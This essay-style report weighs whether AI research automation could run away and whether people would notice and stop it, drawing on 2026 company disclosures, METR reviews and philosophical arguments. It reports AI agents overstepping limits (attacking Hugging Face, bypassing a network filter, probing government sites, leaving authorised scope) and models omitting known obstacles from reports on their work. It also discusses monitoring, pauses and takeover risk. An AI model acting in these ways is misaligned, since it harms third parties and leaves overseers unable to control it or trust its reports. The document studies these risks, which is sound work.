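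As agents take on larger tasks, the people who choose the aim also determine less of the outcome. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did Luna's post-training, the further training that makes a raw model useful, after a short and "fairly underspecified" request. Sol identified suitable training settings, selected the chips and ran the training script. People had decided to create Luna, but Sol made many of the smaller decisions. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI advertised Sol's work as saving its researchers several weeks but left it out of Sol's 81-page system card.

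People also decide whether a model is ready for wider use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before public release. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards.

But people who approve work without directing it see only the options they are given, and often rely on a report by the system that did the work. OpenAI found that both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A researcher could therefore approve a result that she would have rejected if she had run the experiment herself. She may also have less time to check each result, because there is more to review as AI's output grows. Anthropic's employees already have far more new ideas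 and tools than they can pursue.

### Will judgement remain a human job?

People still do most of the work that needs judgement, such as deciding which problems matter, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. Anthropic tested part of this ability using 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed Claude models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the AI's choice or the researcher's was better. It favoured the AI's choice 51% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, from April 2026.

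In those moments, the researcher had chosen badly. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments in which the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. If all of a researcher's decisions were one of these two kinds, Claude would match her overall only if about two-thirds of them were bad (0.68 × 64% + 0.32 × 20% ≈ 50%). Most researchers presumably do better than that, but one who could tell when she was going wrong might already benefit from asking Claude.

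There are good reasons to think that judgement will remain a human job for some time. Developers have made the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, but the value of a research direction may not be clear for months, and people may still disagree about it then. Anthropic concedes that today's training methods might never produce good judgement. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures in models from two companies, even after telling the agents to explore for longer before settling on an approach.

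In the same study, the AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later criticised. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can avoid producing it, developers could use AI reviews as the missing score and train models to improve their judgement. Kirgis and colleagues raise this possibility, but they cannot tell whether the reviewers could distinguish good papers from bad ones. Both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected every paper would have done just as well. Anthropic suspects that judgement may be like explaining jokes, which AI systems used to do badly and now do well.

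It is also unclear how much judgement AI progress needs. Anthropic argues that major new ideas arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Even if Claude never developed good judgement, people could spend nearly all their time choosing research directions while Claude did the rest. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading companies is open-ended research and how much is improving a well-defined score.

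METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. This favours Anthropic's view, because the doubling happened while AI still had these weaknesses. But METR measured progress mostly on tasks that are easy to check, where judgement matters least. In the near future, people's share of the work seems more likely to keep shrinking than to disappear. Research could still go much faster, up to the limit set by the work that people still do.

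People are still needed because AI systems are bad at some parts of research, not because the systems lack goals of their own, so this limit supports the tool objection less than it seems to. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. A slightly higher review score would not mean much, but an agent that recognised a dead end on the second day and started again would have overcome the failure that mattered most in the first two papers.

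## Would people notice a runaway process and stop it?

Defenders of the tool view can reasonably reply that even if a feedback loop needs no agent to drive it, people can still stop it. People launch every large training run and can decline to launch the next one, and thousands of people in AI research are in a position to intervene.

This reply works only if those people notice the acceleration, are able to halt it and choose to halt it, all before it has gone too far. There is currently better evidence that they could halt it than that they would notice it in time or choose to act.

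### Seeing the acceleration

Anthropic has set a threshold for automated research in advance, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous AI abilities. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic meets the threshold if it either has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or observes or expects two years' worth of progress in a single year.

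Anthropic compares that pace with what it would expect without much help from AI, and with the fastest progress it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a doubling from hiring or extra chips would not count. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues. This last condition is well chosen, because it distinguishes a one-time jump in pace from a loop that is getting stronger. Judging whether the company has met the threshold has been much harder than defining it.

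In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker model, automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support it. Part of the evidence was a staff survey with a small sample and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report depended heavily on non-public evidence, such as internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it based that judgment on later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

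In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content (rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026). The gap had nothing to do with research speed, but it shows that a company can overlook a problem for most of a year, even in an area it considers dangerous.

The August report put the acceleration in research at less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not. After reading METR's newer findings, Ajeya Cotra said in a comment quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz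 that it looked as if Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

The analysis that Sam McCandlish of Anthropic promised on 5 November was also to say where the company stood against its policy, ETV Bharat reports. An answer on the threshold came five days later in a document for investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and Zinner compares three versions of its prospectus:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred.
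- On 2 November, it added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

The day before that last version, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

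The admission of 2 November is the most direct evidence available on whether people would notice. Anthropic had a written definition, staff who studied the question and all the data, but it still recognised an acceleration only afterwards. METR's estimate was also late, appearing 13 months after the change in pace, which it dates to around October 2025. In those 13 months, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about two years at the old rate. If the pace had risen to ten times the old rate, Anthropic would have made progress that would otherwise have taken more than ten years.

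That comparison is somewhat unfair, because a tenfold jump would be much easier to spot than a doubling. Staff would notice a decade's worth of discoveries arriving within a year, without needing a year of test scores to detect it. A gradual acceleration is harder to catch because, as in Burtsev's model, it looks at first like ordinary fast progress.

People who study the same data can also disagree about whether progress has sped up. In November 2026, well-informed people were still arguing about whether the pace of AI progress had doubled a year earlier. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) reports an objection from Toby Ord. Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability, and after allowing for that, Ord gets a pace of only about 1.4 times the old one. The AI safety researcher Buck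 Shlegeris replies that the test scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that OpenAI then applied a similar measure to its own models and found only a small increase in their rate of progress.

Anthropic's decision to count expected as well as observed acceleration is a sensible response to this problem. A test score describes research that has already happened, so a company that waits for scores will always decide late. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to check. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

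### Outsiders with a desk in the building

One way to notice a runaway process sooner is to have independent experts inside AI companies all the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. These "embedded evaluators" would have roughly the same access as an employee. ANI (2026) reported that Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others, and that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. According to Mother Jones, Anthropic has said it is giving six METR staff this kind of access to its premises and researchers.

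Having reviewers talk to researchers every week would be a considerable improvement on earlier reviews. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Reviewers in that position learn only what the company has chosen to write down. Someone who talks to researchers every week might hear that experiments had started finishing in days instead of weeks, long before that appeared in a report.

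Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to bank examiners, but Mother Jones finds that the arrangement falls far short of examiners' standards of independence. The company decides which evaluators to admit. METR has disclosed that some of its people are socially close to staff at the companies it examines, and it has since tightened its conflict-of-interest rules. METR's evaluators could help people notice an acceleration, but they have no power to stop a training run, so the company would still decide whether to halt it.

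### Halting it

Meeting Anthropic's threshold does not itself stop research. The policy calls for what Zinner describes as an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether human or AI. It also calls for ambitious security research and systematic checks of how models behave, and Rodriguez lists security good enough to keep out the world's best-resourced hackers. These precautions would make fast research safer, but the company could take all of them without slowing down.

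The evidence that people can stop comes from the pauses of 2026. OpenAI first paused after the discovery that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares the company's latest models for release. OpenAI's largest planned run of this training stayed on hold longer, and OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted the run on 28 August.

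Anthropic also halted external hacking evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It published that account on 31 August, a month after disclosing its three breaches.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, as the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*, instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. OpenAI said it would resume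 training once it was confident in its additional safeguards. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so at least some of the paused work must have restarted within about two months.

OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

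In the most recent and most relevant halt, Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic was delaying the initial training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that no safety incident caused the delay. Amodei wanted better security and alignment before training a next-generation model, and said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following.

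These cases support the objector. The two companies stopped valuable work several times in four months, sometimes at real commercial cost, and the work stopped when they decided it should.

But misbehaviour seems to have prompted every halt except Anthropic's delay in November. A break-in has a victim who complains, and Hugging Face reported the July attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. Research that is accelerating out of control might give no one a reason to complain, and the company doing it would see it as success.

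Most of the pauses were also partial. OpenAI's August pause covered training for release, and Anthropic continued smaller research projects while it delayed its large training run. Amodei concedes that these smaller projects will make up for some of the lost time. A loop that ran mainly on small experiments and better software could keep going through a delay like that.

Outsiders cannot confirm that the November delay took place. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the new one. The company had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model "for more than a month" and presented this as a business risk. The author still believes Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

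All of these halts also happened when development was slow enough to leave room for mistakes. OpenAI's staff investigated suspicious activity in June and advised against stopping the test, and the attack followed in July. When new models are months apart, a company can recover from a misjudgement like that and stop before the next model. If they were a week apart, the same misjudgement could last through several generations of models.

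### A brake that nobody has to pull

Amodei has also proposed a waiting period that would not depend on anyone noticing an acceleration. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make later models more capable. He wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

A fixed wait barely slows progress today but would slow a runaway a great deal. In Ord's analysis, growth can reach infinity only if the time between generations shrinks towards zero, and a fixed wait prevents that. The table shows how many rounds a company could complete in a year if it used each new model to build the next.

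| Time to build each new model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2 |
| 1 month | 12 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3 |
| 1 week | 52 | 17 | 5.4 | 3.8 |

The numbers hold only if work on the next model stops completely during the wait. People and older models could carry on with that work, so the real effect would be smaller. A wait also does not limit how much better each model is than the last, and it would not cover improvements to the software around an existing model.

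Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic's rule exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and that the company decides which projects count. A better method for training a model to follow instructions, for instance, could reasonably be classed as exempt or not. The author, who works with coding agents every day, compares the rule to written instructions that one of those agents ignored twice.

### Choosing to halt it

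The faster progress gets, the more a company loses by pausing. At twice the old pace, a company that pauses for six weeks gives up what used to be about three months of progress. At ten times the old pace, it gives up more than a year's worth, and a rival that keeps going gains that much ground. The incentive to continue would therefore be strongest when progress was fastest, which is also when stopping would matter most.

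Anthropic's rules have already changed under this kind of pressure. Its policy used to include a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect in February 2026 dropped it. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

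The more careful companies have a serious argument for continuing. If they stop and the less careful ones don't, the acceleration happens anyway, with worse people in charge. But every company can make the same argument, and most probably consider themselves the careful one.

Money adds to the pressure to keep going. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the October prospectus as saying that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", which he takes to mean recursive self-improvement, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic would not limit its pace unilaterally. The company needs better models to sell because its financial commitments are so large. According to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026), the amended prospectus lists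 $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for computing. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion.

Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* reports that the founders did tell investors that developing AI safely might mean moderating the pace, especially when AI itself is driving it. The November delay, if it is real, means Anthropic has slowed down a little without waiting for its rivals. Investors did not seem to mind. Tech Trenches notes that the shares rose about 7% that day, although some funds had to buy them because a stock index was adding the company. Six weeks may also have been too short to worry anyone. It is still a better sign than the prospectus gave reason to expect.

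### Who wants to slow down, and who doesn't

The tool objection refers to what "people" would do, and the people in an AI company want different things. Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School has said that an AI lab is often not a single actor, according to 龙's Chinese news report *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. He said it has the lawyers and marketing staff of a trillion-dollar company, researchers who want to build the next model, and others who are sincerely worried about the future.

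Worried insiders have become more vocal. After the letter in July from more than 1,300 employees of leading companies, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September with a public warning (Perrigo 2026, *The AI Tipping Point*). In November, Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, predicted very rapid progress and a possible AI takeover within six to twelve months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape, according to Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Mother Jones describes the most extreme of these timelines as an outlier even among people who worry about such risks.

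In his September essay, Amodei called on the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while President Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang disagreed. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train their models on, so a slowdown could hurt its sales. Trump's opposition matters more, because companies that say they would slow down together need somebody to make sure they all do.

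Anthropic pointed out in *When AI builds itself*, published in June, that a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo, and that a company that secretly continues while the others pause may take the lead. A promise to stop if everyone else stops is therefore worth little unless each company can check that the others have stopped. Providing this check may turn out to be the best use for embedded evaluators. If the same outside organisation had staff at every leading company, which is so far only a possibility, it could tell each one whether the others had really stopped.

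By the end of November, Amodei had concluded that voluntary measures were not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risks of AI depend on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold back a model that worries them. According to UA.News's summary of his proposals, companies would have to assess risks before each training run and before using a model internally, where a research loop would run. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the models, a regulator could block the release of dangerous ones, and the law would require embedded evaluators. A few hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become.

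Critics have long suspected Anthropic of using warnings like these to burden its competitors with regulation. Even if they are right, a compulsory wait could still work, since it would bind Anthropic too. Politics is the greater obstacle, because Trump promised in September never to "stifle" AI, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, and the accord he and six technology companies signed that month is voluntary.

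## What would a reasonable case for worry have to show?

A runaway process needs no agent behind it, and people may fail to stop one in time. But neither of these points shows that one is likely. Anyone who calls an accidental intelligence explosion a reasonable worry has to defend six claims:

1. AI can take over the research steps that people still do, such as choosing questions and dropping ideas that fail. People's share doesn't have to reach zero, but it has to keep shrinking.
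2. The feedback loop is strong enough to outpace diminishing returns, so each round speeds up the next.
3. Gains on tasks with checkable answers carry over to general ability.
4. The process runs a long way before it meets a limit, such as a shortage of chips or data.
5. People don't foresee it, or don't stop it in time.
6. The result is harmful.

None of these claims requires the AI system to have a goal of its own. They are enough to justify worry about accidents caused by misjudgement or competition, but not about a system that starts improving itself unasked.

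The danger can remain even if some of the claims are false. If the third is false, the acceleration would be narrow, but AI that advanced rapidly only in programming and hacking could still do a lot of damage.

### Good's argument in numbered steps

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated Good's short argument with explicit premises. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that people will build AI, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++, unless something prevents it. By "soon" he means within decades, so his conclusion could be true even if years of progress were never made in months.

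The last step depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the one before, 50 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. But if a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%.

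Chalmers expects small gains in design ability to lead to much better designs. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was fairly small, yet Turing helped to create the computer, while the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

Some people deny that intelligence is a single thing that can rise or fall, so Chalmers also gives a version of his argument that doesn't assume it is. This version needs one capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, and a link between that capacity and others that people care about. The link is the third claim on the list. Chalmers says how strong it is remains an open question, and he finds a link to the capacity to do science more plausible than a link to the capacity to be happy.

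He thinks the most likely obstacle is motivation. People may not want to build such systems, or may forbid them, which is roughly what a defender of the tool view hopes. But when he discussed this with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, they agreed that their government would not block the research, because a foreign power might then build them first.

Chalmers also considered AI that only answers questions or carries out set tasks, with no goals of its own. He thought it might pose fewer risks in responsible hands. He thought an intelligence explosion could still happen with such systems, but that it would be "correspondingly limited".

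The present case for worry relies less on the proportionality thesis than Chalmers's did, because progress can also come from running more AI researchers, even if they are no smarter. Chalmers mentions this only in a footnote, as a "population explosion" of artificial researchers that Ray Solomonoff had discussed in 1985, but it has since become the main mechanism in the argument.

### How strong does the evidence have to be?

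In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence. He objects to the assumption that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a long time. Because he considers this implausible at the outset, he says its defenders must give "many excellent reasons" for it, and that showing it is physically possible isn't enough.

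Much of Thorstad's case is that good ideas get harder to find. A billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. He adds that one bottleneck is enough to slow a whole process, and that fast growth often stops without much warning. In a famous model from 1960, the world's population reached infinity in 2026. Growth slowed instead, and the population is now a little over eight billion.

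He complains that the Turing example is "local rather than global". It covers one moment near the birth of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. A sceptic can accept that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. This objection is fair, and it applies to newer evidence too. METR's finding that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled also covers a single period, and gives little evidence about the pace in the next one.

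The best reply is that Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than the worry requires, namely that growth will continue until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. An explosion in the looser sense could stop after six months at ten times today's pace, having produced five years of progress. Thorstad sets aside some weaker economic claims as contentious but worth serious consideration. He also concedes that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge.

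One of Thorstad's arguments depends on the choice of scale. Chess programs have used exponentially more computing power, while their Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen at best linearly. Thorstad takes this as a sign that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. But the Elo scale is logarithmic. A player with a 400-point lead can expect to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player with an 800-point lead about 100 times as much. Measured by that ratio, linear growth in Elo is exponential growth. Chalmers had warned that almost any measure of intelligence on which his own argument works can be rescaled into one on which it fails. It is safer to ask how long a given amount of research takes, since time does not depend on how intelligence is defined.

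### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary, in which he describes the brain as one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He says that the environment, rather than the brain, currently limits what people can do, and that most human intelligence is stored outside the brain, in civilisation. Mind Matters (2018) reports his conclusion that human intelligence will keep increasing with the help of AI, but only linearly, as other scientific achievements do.

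Francois Chollet mocked the idea of intelligence as a superpower that gives its owner almost supernatural control over the environment. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that this describes well how a human looks to a chimpanzee. He added that, from the standpoint of 1517, the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic".

The second comparison supports Chollet's view as much as it undermines it. People in 2017 had much the same brains as people in 1517, so the seemingly magical advances came from five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools, which is where he says intelligence is stored. But this doesn't establish his conclusion. If progress comes from a whole system of people, machines and records, then AI that speeds up the system's research could speed up its progress. Chollet has a good argument against a lone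 machine that thinks itself into superintelligence, but AI companies are building a loop that runs through their staff, chips and data.

His point about the environment still holds as a version of the fourth claim, since even a brilliant researcher has to wait for experimental results. The length of the wait depends on the field. Chan and colleagues note that AI agents can quickly test whether a change to AI software helps, while advances in biology may depend on slower and costlier feedback from the real world.

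Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem. This annoyed the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who calls the theorem trivial because it shows only that no method can beat brute-force search on random problems. The problems that AI researchers work on are not random, and people already solve them much faster than brute force would.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) come closest of these critics to the tool objection. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they class AI with electricity and the internet, which they count as normal even though both transformed society. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, quotes them as viewing AI as "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and as saying that this requires no drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

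Narayanan and Kapoor mainly argue that people adopt technology slowly. A new method has to become a product, and then people have to learn to use it and change how they work. In an example from Narayanan, reported by the publisher O'Reilly, Sam Altman said that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users and fewer than 7% of paying ones had been using its reasoning models on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect recursive self-improvement, if it came, to be an exception.

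The pattern of slow adoption is weakest at AI companies. They don't have to sell a model to themselves, and they understand their own work better than they understand any customer's. Chan and colleagues point out that the systems that matter for AI research are used inside the companies first. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Slow adoption elsewhere therefore does little to weaken the first two claims.

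It has more force against the sixth. If hospitals and factories take years to make use of a better model, even an explosive improvement in models would change most people's lives gradually. But some harms, such as the agents' attack on Hugging Face, don't depend on the victims adopting a new product.

Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is also relevant to the fifth claim. *AI as Normal Technology*, Velikov's summary of it, lists the kinds of control they have in mind, including audits, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and limiting a system's access to what it needs. These are sensible measures, and several were missing or switched off in the incidents of 2026. AI may well stay under control if companies use them, but whether it does depends as much on the companies as on the technology.

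### The fullest current case

Chan and colleagues argue that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for it urgently, but they don't say how probable it is. The table shows what support they give for each of the six claims.

| Claim | What Chan and colleagues offer | How well it supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over the remaining research steps | Trends in coding and in the length of tasks AI can do | Fairly well for tasks with a score, less well for judgement |
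| The loop outpaces diminishing returns | Estimates of r from past research | Moderately, with wide uncertainty |
| Gains carry over to general ability | A description of the problem | They leave it open |
| The process runs far before it meets limits | Possible ways round shortages and delays | Weakly |
| People don't stop it in time | Proposals for reporting, audits and limits on pace | They mostly assume it |
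| The result is harmful | Three ways it could do harm, with examples | Plausibly, but in outline |

For the first claim, they extrapolate that if METR's time horizons keep doubling about every three months, AI will be able to do research projects that take a person several months by mid-2028. A slower trend would not delay this by much. METR put Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in spring 2026. Reaching a four-month project, or about 670 working hours, would take between five and six more doublings. At three months each, those would take until the second half of 2027, and at the older rate of seven months, until about mid-2029.

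The horizon is based on software tasks, so it is weak evidence of the judgement that open-ended research needs, and this is a bigger problem for the extrapolation than its date. Chan and colleagues cite an automated system that thought of ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop, though they add that workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. They also report that GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

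For the second claim, they use Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for three areas of AI research, with central values between 1.2 and 1.9. They calculate what would happen if AI did all the research and nothing else slowed it down. The first doubling of software efficiency would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before. Nine doublings would take 17 months, compared with about 40 at today's pace. By the end, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

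That would be an intelligence explosion in the looser sense. But the 90% ranges for two of the three areas extend below one, where progress fades. Chan and colleagues warn that their estimates of r, like others, may count gains that more chips made possible as software gains. Their calculation also assumes full automation, so it supports the second claim only if the first is true.

They acknowledge uncertainty about the third and fourth. For them, the key question is how widely training on checkable answers generalises beyond fields such as mathematics and coding. They have mixed evidence on computing power and no direct evidence on how much slow steps such as long training runs would delay progress. A company might avoid those runs by repeatedly improving a model it has already trained, but they don't know how far that could go.

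The paper says least about whether people would fail to stop the process. It warns that progress would outpace normal policymaking, but its other points on this are mostly advice on how to prevent that failure. Anthropic recognised its own acceleration late, which is stronger evidence that people would fail to stop it than anything in the paper.

Chan and colleagues' best example of harm is biology, where AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines. Viruses copy and spread themselves, but people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. Faster progress could therefore help attackers more than defenders. Chan and colleagues accept that defence might keep up in mostly digital fields such as hacking, and that AI could also speed up safety research.

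This is enough to show that an explosion is a serious possibility, but not that it is likely, and they do not claim that it is.

### Why multiplying the claims can mislead

A sceptic might assign each claim a probability and multiply. The first five claims together describe an explosion that people fail to prevent. If each has a probability of 0.6, the probability that all five are true is 0.6⁵, or about 0.08. If each has a probability of 0.8, the result is about 0.33. This is a useful check on anyone who concludes that the whole story is plausible because every step is.

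But multiplying the probabilities like this is correct only if the claims are independent, and these are not. Suppose they all depend on whether AI can learn good research judgement, and there is a 0.5 chance that it can. If it can, each claim has a probability of 0.9, and if it can't, each has a probability of 0.3. Each claim still has an overall probability of 0.6, but the chance that all five are true is now (0.9⁵ + 0.3⁵) ÷ 2, or about 0.30, almost four times the earlier answer.

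Evidence for one claim may also count against another. For instance, a stronger loop is easier to notice, so evidence for the second claim may weaken the fifth. If each claim has a probability of 0.6 and we don't know how the claims are related, the chance that all five are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.6. We should instead estimate the probability of each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. For example, if the loop is strong enough to run away, how likely are people to fail to stop the process?

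There may also be several routes to an explosion, such as one company's software, improvements passing between companies, or AI that earns the money to buy more and more chips. If each of these three routes had a probability of 0.08 and they were independent, the chance of at least one leading to an explosion would be about 0.22. The routes overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but no lower than 0.08.

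The number of claims is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who split the five claims into ten and gave each a probability of 0.6 would get 0.006, even with no new evidence about AI.

### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to, and nine were academics. The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing more advanced AI, faster and better each time, until the process sustains itself without people. They told the interviewees that some thinkers expect this and asked, "Do you expect this dynamic? Are you skeptical of parts?"

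Twenty of the 25 called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 expressed technical doubts about explosive growth, so at least 11 must have had such doubts and still counted automated research among the worst risks. Some of them may have been thinking of harm that needs no explosion, such as a company gaining too much power.

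Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. People at the companies said they had seen earlier objections proved wrong. Sceptics replied that companies that depend on investors have reasons to exaggerate. Academics face pressures too, and one participant said that anyone who raises the subject at a university risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

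The sample can't show what AI researchers in general believe. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about one in seven took part. They found many of the invitees through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, or through recommendations from other participants, which favours people who already take the subject seriously. The interviews also took place just before the acceleration that METR dates to around October 2025.

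Larger surveys have asked when AI will match people, which doesn't tell us how fast it will improve afterwards. Thorstad cites two from 2016. The median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within 40 years in one survey and by 2050 in the other. In one of the two, the wording of the question moderately affected the answers.

Individual forecasters have a poor record. According to Chalmers, Good expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, and Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the singularity would come by 2021, an estimate he later dropped. Vernor Vinge's range for greater-than-human intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has not yet passed. The failed forecasts are a reason to distrust precise dates, including mid-2028. They are much weaker evidence that an explosion won't happen, because it could happen later than forecast.

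### Believing in an explosion and guarding against one

Thorstad puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion. Chalmers divides it, asking believers to show that nothing will prevent one and doubters to say which obstacle they expect. Thorstad's rule is reasonable for deciding what to believe, as long as the evidence he demands is proportionate to the claim.

A precaution can be reasonable even when the danger is unlikely. Few people who buy fire insurance believe that their house will burn down. Chalmers writes that if there is "even a small chance" of an intelligence explosion, people should think about how to influence its outcome. Taken literally, this reasoning would apply to almost any disaster one can imagine. A reasonable precaution needs some evidence that the danger is real, and it has to reduce the danger enough to outweigh its drawbacks.

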